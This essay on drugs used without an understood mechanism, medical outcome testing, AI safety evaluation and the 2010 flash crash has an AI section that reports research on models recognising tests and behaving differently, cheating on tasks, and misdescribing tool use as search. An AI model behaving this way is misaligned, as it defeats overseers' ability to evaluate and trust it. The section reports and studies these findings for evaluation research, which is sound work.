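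Nobody has established why quieting these cells causes unconsciousness. In 2024 Adam Eisen, Earl Miller and colleagues recorded activity in the cortex of macaques under propofol and found that the activity took longer and longer to settle after a disturbance such as a sound. They suggested that consciousness is lost when the brain can no longer keep its activity within a stable range. Other researchers emphasise the circuits that control sleep or a breakdown in communication between brain regions.

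### Lithium

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade discovered lithium's effect on mania in 1949 while testing a wrong theory. He suspected that manic patients had something toxic in their urine, so he injected the urine into guinea pigs. He used a lithium salt in these experiments because it dissolved easily, and the animals became placid, perhaps because the dose was poisoning them. Cade then tried lithium on himself and on ten patients with mania, who improved strikingly. Doctors began using lithium widely only later, and the FDA did not approve it until 1970.

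Lithium is a single charged atom, so it can affect many enzymes that normally use magnesium. Two have received the most attention. One of them recycles inositol, a sugar-like molecule that cells use to pass on signals. In 1982, building on the discovery that lithium inhibits this enzyme, Michael Berridge and colleagues proposed that lithium makes overactive cells run short of inositol first, which calms them without affecting other cells. The idea was attractive because it explained why lithium has little effect on healthy people's mood.

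Gregory Moore and colleagues tested this explanation in patients in 1999 by measuring inositol in their brains with a scanner. Inositol fell within about a week of the first dose, but the patients' mood took several weeks to improve. Low inositol might start a slower process that relieves the illness, but it can't be the whole explanation.

The second candidate is an enzyme called GSK-3. Peter Klein and Douglas Melton showed in 1996 that lithium inhibits it directly, which explained why lithium makes frog embryos develop abnormally. A drug that blocked only the inositol enzyme did not have that effect. In a later study, mice with half the usual amount of one form of GSK-3 behaved like mice on lithium in tests used to screen antidepressants. These tests do not closely model bipolar disorder, though, and lithium only partly inhibits GSK-3 at the concentrations doctors use.

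In a 2015 study from the Salk Institute, researchers grew nerve cells from the skin cells of people with bipolar disorder and found that the nerve cells fired too readily. Lithium reduced the firing in cells from patients who had responded to the drug, but not in cells from patients who hadn't. This suggests that lithium may work for different reasons in different people.

The most prominent recent finding about lithium concerns Alzheimer's disease. In 2025 Liviu Aron, Bruce Yankner and colleagues at Harvard measured metals in the brains of people who had died with and without memory loss. Only lithium was clearly lower in people with mild cognitive impairment, the stage that can precede Alzheimer's. Mice on a low-lithium diet developed more of the protein deposits typical of the disease, partly through increased GSK-3 activity. This strengthens the case that lithium acts on GSK-3 in the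 brain, even at tiny natural concentrations, but doesn't show that this is how it prevents mania. After 77 years, researchers have candidate targets for lithium's effect on mood but no accepted explanation.

### Metformin

Metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, is one of the most widely prescribed drugs in the world. It descends from a compound in goat's rue, a plant that herbalists had long used. The French doctor Jean Sterne reported its use in patients in 1957. In 2012, Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues could not assign it a reasonable target, and in 2021 *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* still described its function as unclear.

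Doctors knew more about what metformin did to patients than about which molecule it acted on. In a study from 2000, it lowered glucose release from the livers of people with diabetes by about a quarter. Most of the search for a target therefore took place in liver cells. Two groups reported in 2000 that metformin inhibits complex I, a large assembly of proteins that helps mitochondria extract energy from food. The next year another group found that it activates AMPK, an enzyme that responds when a cell is short of energy. The two findings fit together, since a cell with an inhibited complex I would run short of energy, switch on AMPK and stop making glucose.

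In 2010, Marc Foretz, Benoit Viollet and colleagues removed AMPK from the livers of mice, and metformin still lowered the animals' blood glucose. Many of the experiments that pointed to complex I used metformin at concentrations far above those in patients' blood, which weakened that evidence too. In 2016, John Buse and colleagues gave people a delayed-release form of metformin that mostly stays in the gut. Much less of the drug reached the blood than with standard metformin, but glucose fell almost as much, which suggests that the liver may not be the main organ involved.

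Recent work has not settled how metformin lowers blood glucose. In late 2024, Colleen Reczek, Navdeep Chandel and colleagues gave mice a yeast enzyme that can stand in for complex I and that metformin does not inhibit. Metformin lowered blood glucose less in these mice than in normal ones, which is strong evidence that complex I matters. In 2025, Hsiao-Yun Lin, Makoto Fukuda and colleagues found evidence that metformin acts in the brain. In mice bred without a protein called Rap1 in the forebrain, low doses of metformin did not lower blood glucose, although insulin did. In normal mice, a tiny amount of metformin put directly into the brain was enough to lower it.

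Both results could be right, because metformin may act in different organs at different doses. In *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?*, an essay on drug research, Shaywitz (2026) lists AMPK, complex I and gut bacteria as competing explanations and finds little consensus on a single mechanism. If metformin has no single mechanism, some of the 69-year lag is due to researchers looking for one.

### Paracetamol

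Doctors first tried paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) in the 1890s and then neglected it for half a century. It went on sale as Tylenol in 1955. In 1972, Vane and Roderick Flower seemed to have explained how the drug works. They found that it blocked prostaglandin production much more in rabbit brain tissue than in dog spleen tissue, which would explain why it relieves pain and fever but does little for a swollen joint.

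It was harder to explain why the brain should differ. In 2002 researchers found a variant of cyclooxygenase in dog brains that paracetamol blocked strongly, and they named it COX-3. It seemed to be paracetamol's missing target until others showed that the human version of the gene is read differently and does not produce a working enzyme of this kind.

In 2005 Edward Högestätt, Peter Zygmunt and colleagues proposed that paracetamol relieves pain through a substance the body makes from it. They gave paracetamol to rats and found that the brain and spinal cord had turned some of it into AM404, which acts on receptors involved in pain and raises the activity of the body's own cannabinoids. Many researchers came to think that the pain relief happens in the brain and spinal cord.

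Two teams challenged parts of this account in 2025. A group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported that AM404 also forms in pain-sensing nerves outside the brain, where it blocks the sodium channels that the nerves need to fire. Suzetrigine, a painkiller approved in January 2025, was designed to block one of these channels. Researchers at Indiana University found that paracetamol inhibits an enzyme that makes one of the body's cannabinoids. They proposed that the drug relieves pain by reducing a cannabinoid signal, whereas in the usual AM404 account, it increases one. Neither explanation is accepted yet.

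Researchers explained the drug's main danger far sooner. Doctors in Britain reported in 1966 that overdoses destroyed the liver, and by 1973 Jerry Mitchell and colleagues had used mice to work out why. The liver turns a little of each dose into a toxic substance and neutralises it with glutathione. A large overdose uses up the glutathione, and the toxic substance then damages the liver. This gave doctors a reason to try drugs that replenish glutathione, and one of them, acetylcysteine, is now the standard antidote. The incident lag was seven years, while the explanation lag for pain relief has passed 70, though the death of liver cells is also much easier to study than relief from a headache.

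| Drug | First use counted | Target | Pathway | Why patients improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1975 (76 years) | 1971 (72 years) | Mostly explained by 1972 for pain and fever |
| General anaesthetics | 1846 | 2003 for propofol and etomidate (157 years after ether); several candidates for gases | Partly known; differs between drugs | Unexplained |
| Lithium | 1949 | Two main candidates | Disputed | Unexplained |
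| Metformin | 1957 | Disputed | Disputed | Partly explained; the liver releases less glucose |
| Paracetamol | 1955 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

### How many drugs lack a known mechanism?

These five drugs are famous partly because they were hard to explain, so they can't show how common the problem is. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues lowered the estimated share of FDA-approved drugs with no known target to about 1%, which suggests that the problem is rare, though other figures in the same paper are less reassuring.

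Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues used software to compare each drug's structure with those of compounds known to bind some 2,500 targets. When a strong resemblance suggested a target, they searched the literature for evidence of it. In a list of 1,431 drugs approved around the world, this reduced the number with no known target from 352 to 44, or about 3%. They also examined 839 drugs from a third collection, after removing those already covered by their main database. The databases gave targets for 283 of these, and the literature search found targets for another 340. That left 216, or 26%, without a target. The researchers report only 3% for this collection, which is 216 as a share of the 6,554 entries they started with. They had excluded most of those entries early, usually because they had no listed medical use.

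Identifying a drug's target is also the lowest standard for explaining how it works. The team predicted and confirmed that three cough medicines bind to the sigma receptor. One of them, cloperastine, was known as an antihistamine, which explained why it made people sleepy but not why they stopped coughing. Sigma receptors are linked to coughing, so the new target makes sense. But the researchers caution that a drug can bind to a target without working through it in a living animal, and many drugs act through several targets at once.

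*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) classified the mechanisms of all new drugs that the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved from 2013 to 2023. It put 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs (8.4%) in the "unclear" category, compared with 12 of the EMA's 424 (2.8%). Of the 49, 32 were among the 185 drugs that only the FDA had approved. Among the rest of the FDA's drugs, the share was about 4%.

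Lau and Seifert take the difference as a sign that the FDA is more willing to accept drugs whose action is not fully understood. They may be right, but the difference could also arise because companies do not always apply to both agencies, and because the EMA's list leaves out drugs that individual European countries approve themselves.

Their categories also make it easy for a drug to count as explained. The list includes "antibody" and "vaccine", which describe the type of product rather than how it works. By this standard, aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, counts as explained. It binds to and removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA approved it on that basis in 2021, but the EMA rejected it, partly because there was too little evidence that removing amyloid helped patients. Researchers knew the drug's target and had a proposed pathway, but couldn't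 say whether or why patients would improve.

Estimates of the share of drugs whose mechanism is unexplained range from 1% to 26%. The 8.4% for recent FDA approvals is lower than the 17% for approvals from 2000 to 2015, but the drop may not reflect progress because the two figures come from different researchers using different definitions.

### Drugs found by effect and drugs found by target

Researchers can look for a drug in two ways. They can test substances on cells, animals or people and keep whatever has the desired effect, which is how Cade found lithium. Or they can pick a target they believe causes the disease and look for something that acts on it, which gives them at least the beginning of an explanation of how the drug works.

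From the 1980s most drug companies moved to searching by target, because they could now clone genes and produce the proteins they wanted to test. *How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) examined 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008, and found 75 that were first in class, meaning they worked by a new mechanism. Fifty of these were small molecules, the ordinary drugs that chemists can synthesise. Researchers had found 28 of the 50 by effect and only 17 by target, even though the industry had concentrated on targets.

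The result surprised many people in the industry and revived interest in searching by effect. Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann then extended the period to 2013 in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) and got nearly the opposite result. Of 113 first-in-class drugs, 78 came from a chosen target and 33 did not. The results differ partly because the 78 include 33 biologics, such as antibodies, while Swinney and Anthony's comparison of 28 with 17 leaves biologics out. But even among small molecules, 45 came from targets, so the extra years and how each team classified the drugs must matter too.

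Eder and colleagues also objected to treating every drug found without a target as a success for screening. Only eight of these drugs came from testing large numbers of compounds to see what they did. Another 25 started from a compound whose effects people already knew. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, derives from a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine.

A drug found without a target can still be explained before any patient takes it. Nitisinone, one of the 33 drugs found this way, came from a family of weedkillers. Researchers worked out which enzyme it blocks, realised that blocking this enzyme might help children with a rare inherited liver disease, and only then began to develop it as a medicine.

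More recent approvals rely even more on known targets. Okuyama (2023), in *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022*, counted 168 first-in-class drugs. Small molecules made up nearly two-thirds of them in 2011–2014, but their share later fell as the shares of antibodies, gene therapies and nucleic-acid drugs grew. Okuyama did not record how each drug was found, but it is hard to design an antibody or a replacement gene without first deciding what it should bind or replace. The list is a poor guide to how many new drugs remain unexplained, because a drug qualified as first in class only if its target was new, which excluded drugs with no known target.

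### Are newer drugs explained sooner?

For targets the answer is yes, largely because researchers now often choose the target before they have a drug. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001, is a good example. Researchers found an abnormal chromosome in patients' white blood cells in 1960, and by 1985 they knew that it produces an abnormal protein that could drive the cancer. Chemists then made a drug to block that protein. The explanation came 16 years before the drug's approval, so the lag was negative.

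To see whether science has also become faster, we need to look at drugs found by their effects. Lenalidomide, a blood-cancer drug derived from thalidomide, is an encouraging case. The FDA approved it in 2005, and researchers found its target only several years later (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022, *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*). By 2014, about nine years after approval, they had established that the drug attaches to a protein that marks other proteins for destruction and redirects it to two that the cancer cells need. Risdiplam, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, was also found by its effects, but researchers had worked out its mechanism before the FDA approved it in 2020. It changes how cells process the message from a backup gene, so that they make more of a protein the patient lacks.

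Two successes don't establish a trend. Leaving out unexplained drugs also distorts the average lag most for recent launches, since a drug launched in 2015 and explained by 2026 cannot have a lag of more than 11 years. A fairer comparison would measure the share of all drugs launched in each decade that were explained within, say, ten years.

The older lags also depend on when the necessary tools arrived. Merck was selling morphine by 1827, Bayer launched aspirin in 1899, and penicillin came into general use in the 1940s. Researchers found how penicillin damages bacteria in 1965, aspirin's pathway in 1971 and the receptors for morphine in 1973. The lags run from about 20 years to nearly 150, but the explanations all came within eight years of each other. By then biochemists could label a molecule with radioactivity and follow it, which was impossible in 1827. Researchers studying a drug launched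 today have such tools from the start, so the lag ought to be shorter. But metformin's lag has been long even though researchers have had these tools for most of its history.

There is much less sign of progress in explaining why patients improve. Daclatasvir, a hepatitis C drug, acts on a known viral protein, but Vincent and colleagues note that this does not explain how it can work with fewer than one drug molecule for every thousand copies of the protein. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, binds to many receptors, and after more than fifty years researchers still debate which of them matter. Even a good explanation can change later. Shaywitz cites drugs that block VEGF, a signal tumours use to grow blood vessels. Their inventors expected them to starve the tumour, but later work suggested that they may also temporarily make its chaotic vessels more normal, which helps chemotherapy enter the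 tumour.

These comparisons use a selected sample, because most lists cover drugs that are still in use or that somebody found worth studying. Phenacetin, a painkiller sold from the 1880s, has largely disappeared because it damaged kidneys. The body turns it into paracetamol, so its pain relief was never fully explained either. If unexplained drugs are more likely to be dropped because they cause harm, the lists overstate how well the drugs people have taken are understood. But well-explained drugs disappear too. Rofecoxib, a painkiller designed to block only the second form of the enzyme that aspirin blocks, left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Chemists who know a drug's target can also design a better drug to replace it. Lithium has stayed in use partly because nobody knows enough about how it works to design a replacement.

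## Can something be supervised safely without being explained?

Nobody can explain how lithium prevents mania, but doctors know how to prescribe it without poisoning people. A helpful dose is not far below a harmful one, so they regularly measure the lithium in a patient's blood and adjust the dose. Earlier doctors worked out the safe range by observing patients at different blood levels. This is a simple kind of outcome testing, which means judging something by measured results without relying on its mechanism.

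For decades, medicine has used outcome testing on products even when nobody can explain how they work. The tests have shown that some treatments that made sense in theory killed people, but testers have also missed terrible harms.

### How medicine supervises what it cannot explain

The US statute reproduced in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lists seven grounds for refusing to approve a new drug, and an unknown mechanism is not one of them. Three grounds concern safety, and the others concern effectiveness, manufacturing, patent paperwork and misleading labels. A company must supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works, which means well-controlled studies by qualified experts. One such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it. Congress began requiring safety tests in 1938 and added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, according to the Congressional Research Service's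 *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*.

Trials need controls because patients often recover on their own, feel better because they expect to, or look better to a hopeful doctor. The federal regulation on trials, which CustomsMobile's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* reproduces, gives these reasons. Investigators therefore compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment and assign patients to each at random. Random assignment tends to spread every other influence evenly across the groups, including influences nobody has thought of. If the groups are large and the one given the drug does much better, the drug is the likely cause, even if nobody knows how it works.

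Companies test drugs in stages, so that few people take a drug while researchers know least about it. A company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and can start human trials 30 days later, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The first trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and gradually increasing doses. Later ones involve hundreds of patients, then often thousands.

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A trial of 3,000 patients with no deaths from liver failure therefore rules out only a rate much above one in 1,000. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 would probably cause no deaths in such a trial, but would kill about 100 people if a million took it.

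For this reason, supervision continues after approval. Doctors and companies report side effects, and the FDA can withdraw a drug that proves unsafe. If the danger is imminent, the health secretary can suspend approval immediately. Labels also limit how people use a drug, with sections on dosage, overdosage and pregnancy. Federal regulations require a label to disclose when a drug's mode of action is unknown, which is why modafinil's label includes the statement.

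### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A strong case for outcome testing comes from a trial of heart drugs that doctors thought they understood. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and many prescribed them on the theory that suppressing the beats would save lives.

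Investigators began testing the theory at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. They tried patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine to find a drug that suppressed their extra beats. Of the first 2,309 patients, 1,727 responded, and the investigators randomly assigned only these to an active drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

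*Preliminary report* (1989) gave the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. In the final analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
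|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. If the drugs had no effect on deaths, a split this uneven would occur by chance in far fewer than one trial in a thousand. The investigators kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early too because of excess deaths.

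Researchers knew what these drugs did to heart cells and to the heartbeat, but not whether they helped patients live longer, which is still unknown for many medicines. The trial's final analysis described the mechanism behind the deaths as unknown, but the investigators could still stop giving patients the drugs.

The trial also shows how outcome testing can go wrong. The FDA had approved encainide and flecainide in the mid-1980s for patients with more serious rhythm problems, on evidence that the drugs suppressed abnormal beats. Suppression was a measured outcome, but it was used as a substitute for the outcome that mattered to patients, and nobody had checked that one predicted the other.

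### Is accuracy enough?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew on similar cases to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with extensive operations, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because lung cancer and death were more common in this group than in the placebo group.

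London concludes that where people know little about causes, as in much of medicine, a careful test is more reliable than a theory. Rejecting the more accurate of two systems because it is harder to explain can therefore lead to deaths. But London doesn't think a good score is enough, and argues that regulators should approve an AI system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific use, after trials that compare it with ordinary care. Hospitals should then keep checking it.

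A well-known project on pneumonia is a hard case for this view. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe how researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which patients would die. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers feared that their most accurate program, a neural network, had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use that program.

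London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake was using it to answer a different question. That is right, but somebody has to notice that the questions differ. More testing on the same records would have made the program look better. A trial that used it to make real decisions could have revealed the problem, though perhaps only after some patients with asthma had gone home and died. Researchers found the danger without such a trial because they could read one of the programs.

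Other philosophers object that an accurate prediction helps patients only if a doctor uses it well. A doctor who can't see the reason for a warning may ignore a good one or follow a bad one. Outcome testing can account for this problem if investigators measure how patients fare when their doctors use the system, not just how accurate its predictions are. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

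### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It seemed safe because even huge doses did not kill laboratory rodents. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and Grünenthal withdrew it that November. By then it had harmed around 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy.

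In 2010, 53 years after thalidomide went on sale, Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues found the protein through which it causes birth defects. They fixed the drug to tiny beads, looked for proteins that stuck to it, and found cereblon, the protein through which lenalidomide also works. Zebrafish with an altered cereblon that thalidomide could not bind developed more normally when exposed to the drug. In 2018 two teams reported that thalidomide makes human cells destroy SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs. This doesn't happen in mice, which helps to explain why the drug rarely causes such defects in them.

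Knowing in 1957 how thalidomide causes birth defects would probably have prevented the harm, but nobody could have known it. The drug acts through the system cells use to mark proteins for destruction, which biologists did not work out until around 1980. A rule against selling unexplained drugs would have kept thalidomide off the market, along with aspirin and many other medicines people relied on.

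Better testing was possible. Some companies already gave new drugs to pregnant animals in the 1950s, and within months of thalidomide's withdrawal researchers produced similar defects in rabbits. But the choice of species mattered, and a company that tested only mice might have felt reassured. An ordinary randomised trial could also have missed the danger, because trials of a sedative measure sleep, and thalidomide did help people sleep. Investigators would have had to include pregnant women and examine their babies. Systematic records of births might have worked faster, since these defects are so rare that a handful of cases among the children of women who took the same drug should raise the alarm.

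The United States largely escaped the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, would not accept the manufacturer's evidence of safety. A British doctor had reported nerve damage in adults who took the drug, and Kelsey asked for evidence that it would not harm a fetus. She didn't know how thalidomide worked, but she knew to ask about the fetus because in the 1940s she had worked on research showing that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine as adult rabbits do.

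Kelsey relied on the safety law of 1938. In 1962, Congress responded to the disaster by requiring drugs to be effective, but this would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. A more relevant change that year was that a drug could no longer go on sale simply because the FDA had failed to object in time.

In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Researchers did not identify cereblon, the protein thalidomide binds to when it causes birth defects, until 2010, but the FDA could control the danger because it knew who was at risk and when.

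### When does outcome testing work?

The same reasoning has long appealed to people who write about AI. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, argued that people can accept drugs nobody fully understands because testing would very likely have exposed any hidden dangers. He wanted equally rigorous tests for AI systems whose reasoning people can't see, though he doubted that an agency like the FDA would be practical for them.

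How far the comparison holds depends on what makes drug tests informative. A trial result applies to later patients only if they take the same product, which is why a company must give the FDA a full account of a drug's composition and manufacture. Later patients must also use the drug much as the trial's patients did. The harms must be detectable by someone looking for them, and small enough at first for supervisors to act before they spread, which was not true of thalidomide. Finally, the product must not behave differently because someone is testing it, which is not a concern with drugs.

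Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI developed deployment simulation, an AI test that resembles a drug trial, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply, and have a new model write its own. They count how often the new model misbehaves to forecast how often it will do so after release, then check the forecast against real conversations. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool.

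The product in this study kept changing. OpenAI used four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026, a shorter period than the average patient spent in the arrhythmia trial. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. So a good result for one model is a poor guarantee for the next. A developer could keep a model fixed for longer, and its copies would then be more alike than any two batches of pills. But customers could still change its behaviour by giving it new instructions and tools.

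People also use AI models for far more purposes than anyone can test. London's advice to approve a system for one task suits a program that checks photographs of the retina, but it is hard to apply to a general assistant, whose users decide the tasks. Deployment simulation deals with this by sampling real requests, but people may ask a more capable model for different things. Such changes mattered less than one might expect for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues estimate that if they had reproduced the model's working environment perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. That estimate covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations but excludes business customers and coding agents, whose uses may change more.

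In practice their largest error was much bigger. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. For misbehaviour whose rate changed substantially, the simulation still predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses.

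Rare harms are a greater problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a model fails once in ten million conversations, a test of a million has about a one in ten chance of including a failure, while a billion real conversations would include about 100. Graders also find some kinds of misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They could miss these if later models wrote out less of their reasoning.

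The harm from a drug is usually limited to the people who take it, though thalidomide was an exception. An AI agent can act on computers belonging to people who never chose to use it, and one flaw can affect every copy of a model on the same day. Withdrawing a product after the first reports of harm works only if the first failures are small enough to recover from.

### Do AI models behave differently in tests?

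Patients may feel better simply because they are in a trial, so investigators don't tell them who is getting the placebo. With AI, evaluators may need to hide from the model itself whether it is being tested.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and to limit their pollution fully only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. AI models can learn to tell tests from real use even when nobody programs them to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

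*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them records of both and asking which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models began the year with almost no measurable awareness of being tested and have since nearly caught up.

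A model that can recognise a test when asked might not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, or might behave the same even if it does. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. Anthropic's researchers then partly suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so the perfect score had been misleading.

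Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

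Two other experiments may fit Hsu and Arnesen's results, though they seem to contradict them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias in the models' answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but only 7% after a similar note. With the same note, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Both notes also mentioned that the test concerned the model's behaviour, which hints at its purpose and may explain the apparent contradiction. peralice calls the Fable finding tentative, and it rests on a single task.

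Anthropic looks for such effects inside its models. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts contained signs that the model had recognised a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and nobody can correct for the error without knowing its direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises this omission.

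At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Drug regulators don't have this problem, because a drug can't recognize that it is being tested.

Developers have two main ways to repair such tests, and the first is to make them look like real use. GPT-5.2 classified almost all of the traditional tests that OpenAI showed it as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Simulated conversations are a good way to blind tests of common behaviour, but they can't easily cover dangerous situations that seldom come up in real conversations. For those, developers still have to invent scenarios, which models may recognise as tests.

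The other way is to work on the model's internals, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers understood the model very incompletely, and they derived their most effective tool from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Like Kelsey, they did not need a full explanation to improve an outcome test. But they needed to know that they had suppressed the model's awareness of the test and not changed its behaviour in some other way, and Google DeepMind considers establishing this one of the main difficulties of the approach.

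## Did regulators' understanding keep up with high-frequency trading?

Drug regulators mostly judge one product at a time, which works less well when the harm comes from how products interact. For example, two pricing programs reacting to each other raised the price of a book about flies above $1.7 million. Stock markets now depend on thousands of trading programs, and the firms that write them keep them secret.

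An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the waiting offers to buy or sell at each price. A trade happens when somebody accepts the best offer on the other side. Market makers offer both to buy and to sell throughout the day and earn the small gap between the two prices, while trying not to hold much themselves. An investor with a lot to sell usually uses an execution program, which splits the order into small pieces and feeds them into the market.

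High-frequency trading usually means automated trading in which programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, though the term has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). In early May 2010, about 15 high-frequency accounts did a third of all trading in the E-mini, a popular futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

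### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two US agencies investigated the crash together: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises shares. Much of the timeline below comes from their report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017). All times are US Eastern.

Markets were already falling that Thursday because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in the shares it owned. Its execution program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order would be completed.

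High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts. At about 2:41 the high-frequency traders started selling theirs, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. Then they began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This increased trading volume without adding real buyers, and Waddell & Reed's program sold faster because it tied its pace of selling to volume.

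Some arithmetic shows how much this mattered. On the previous three days, traders had exchanged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace the program would have needed

75,000 ÷ (0.09 × 5,900) ≈ 141 minutes

to finish. It took about 20. In the first 13 minutes it sold 35,000 contracts, which at 9% implies a total volume of about 30,000 a minute, five times the usual.

By 2:45:28, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. The exchange's software then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

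The strangest prices came afterwards, in individual shares. Many firms had switched off their trading programs, and some shares had hardly any buyers left. The consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. The one-cent bid was a "stub quote", a price that a market maker posts only to meet a duty to offer one and never expects anyone to accept. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, but only those at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level, so anyone whose automatic order had sold shares at half price had to bear the loss.

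### The official explanation

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the crash and was mostly a list of hypotheses. The agencies had found no sign of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but they could not rule these out. They had already noticed the large seller, whom they could not legally name, and noted that this trader and others had hedged on a similar scale before.

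Regulators' main obstacle was data. Traders acted in microseconds, but exchanges and firms kept records in different formats, and staff had to collect much of it by hand and check it. Reconstructing a few hours of trading meant going through millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points.

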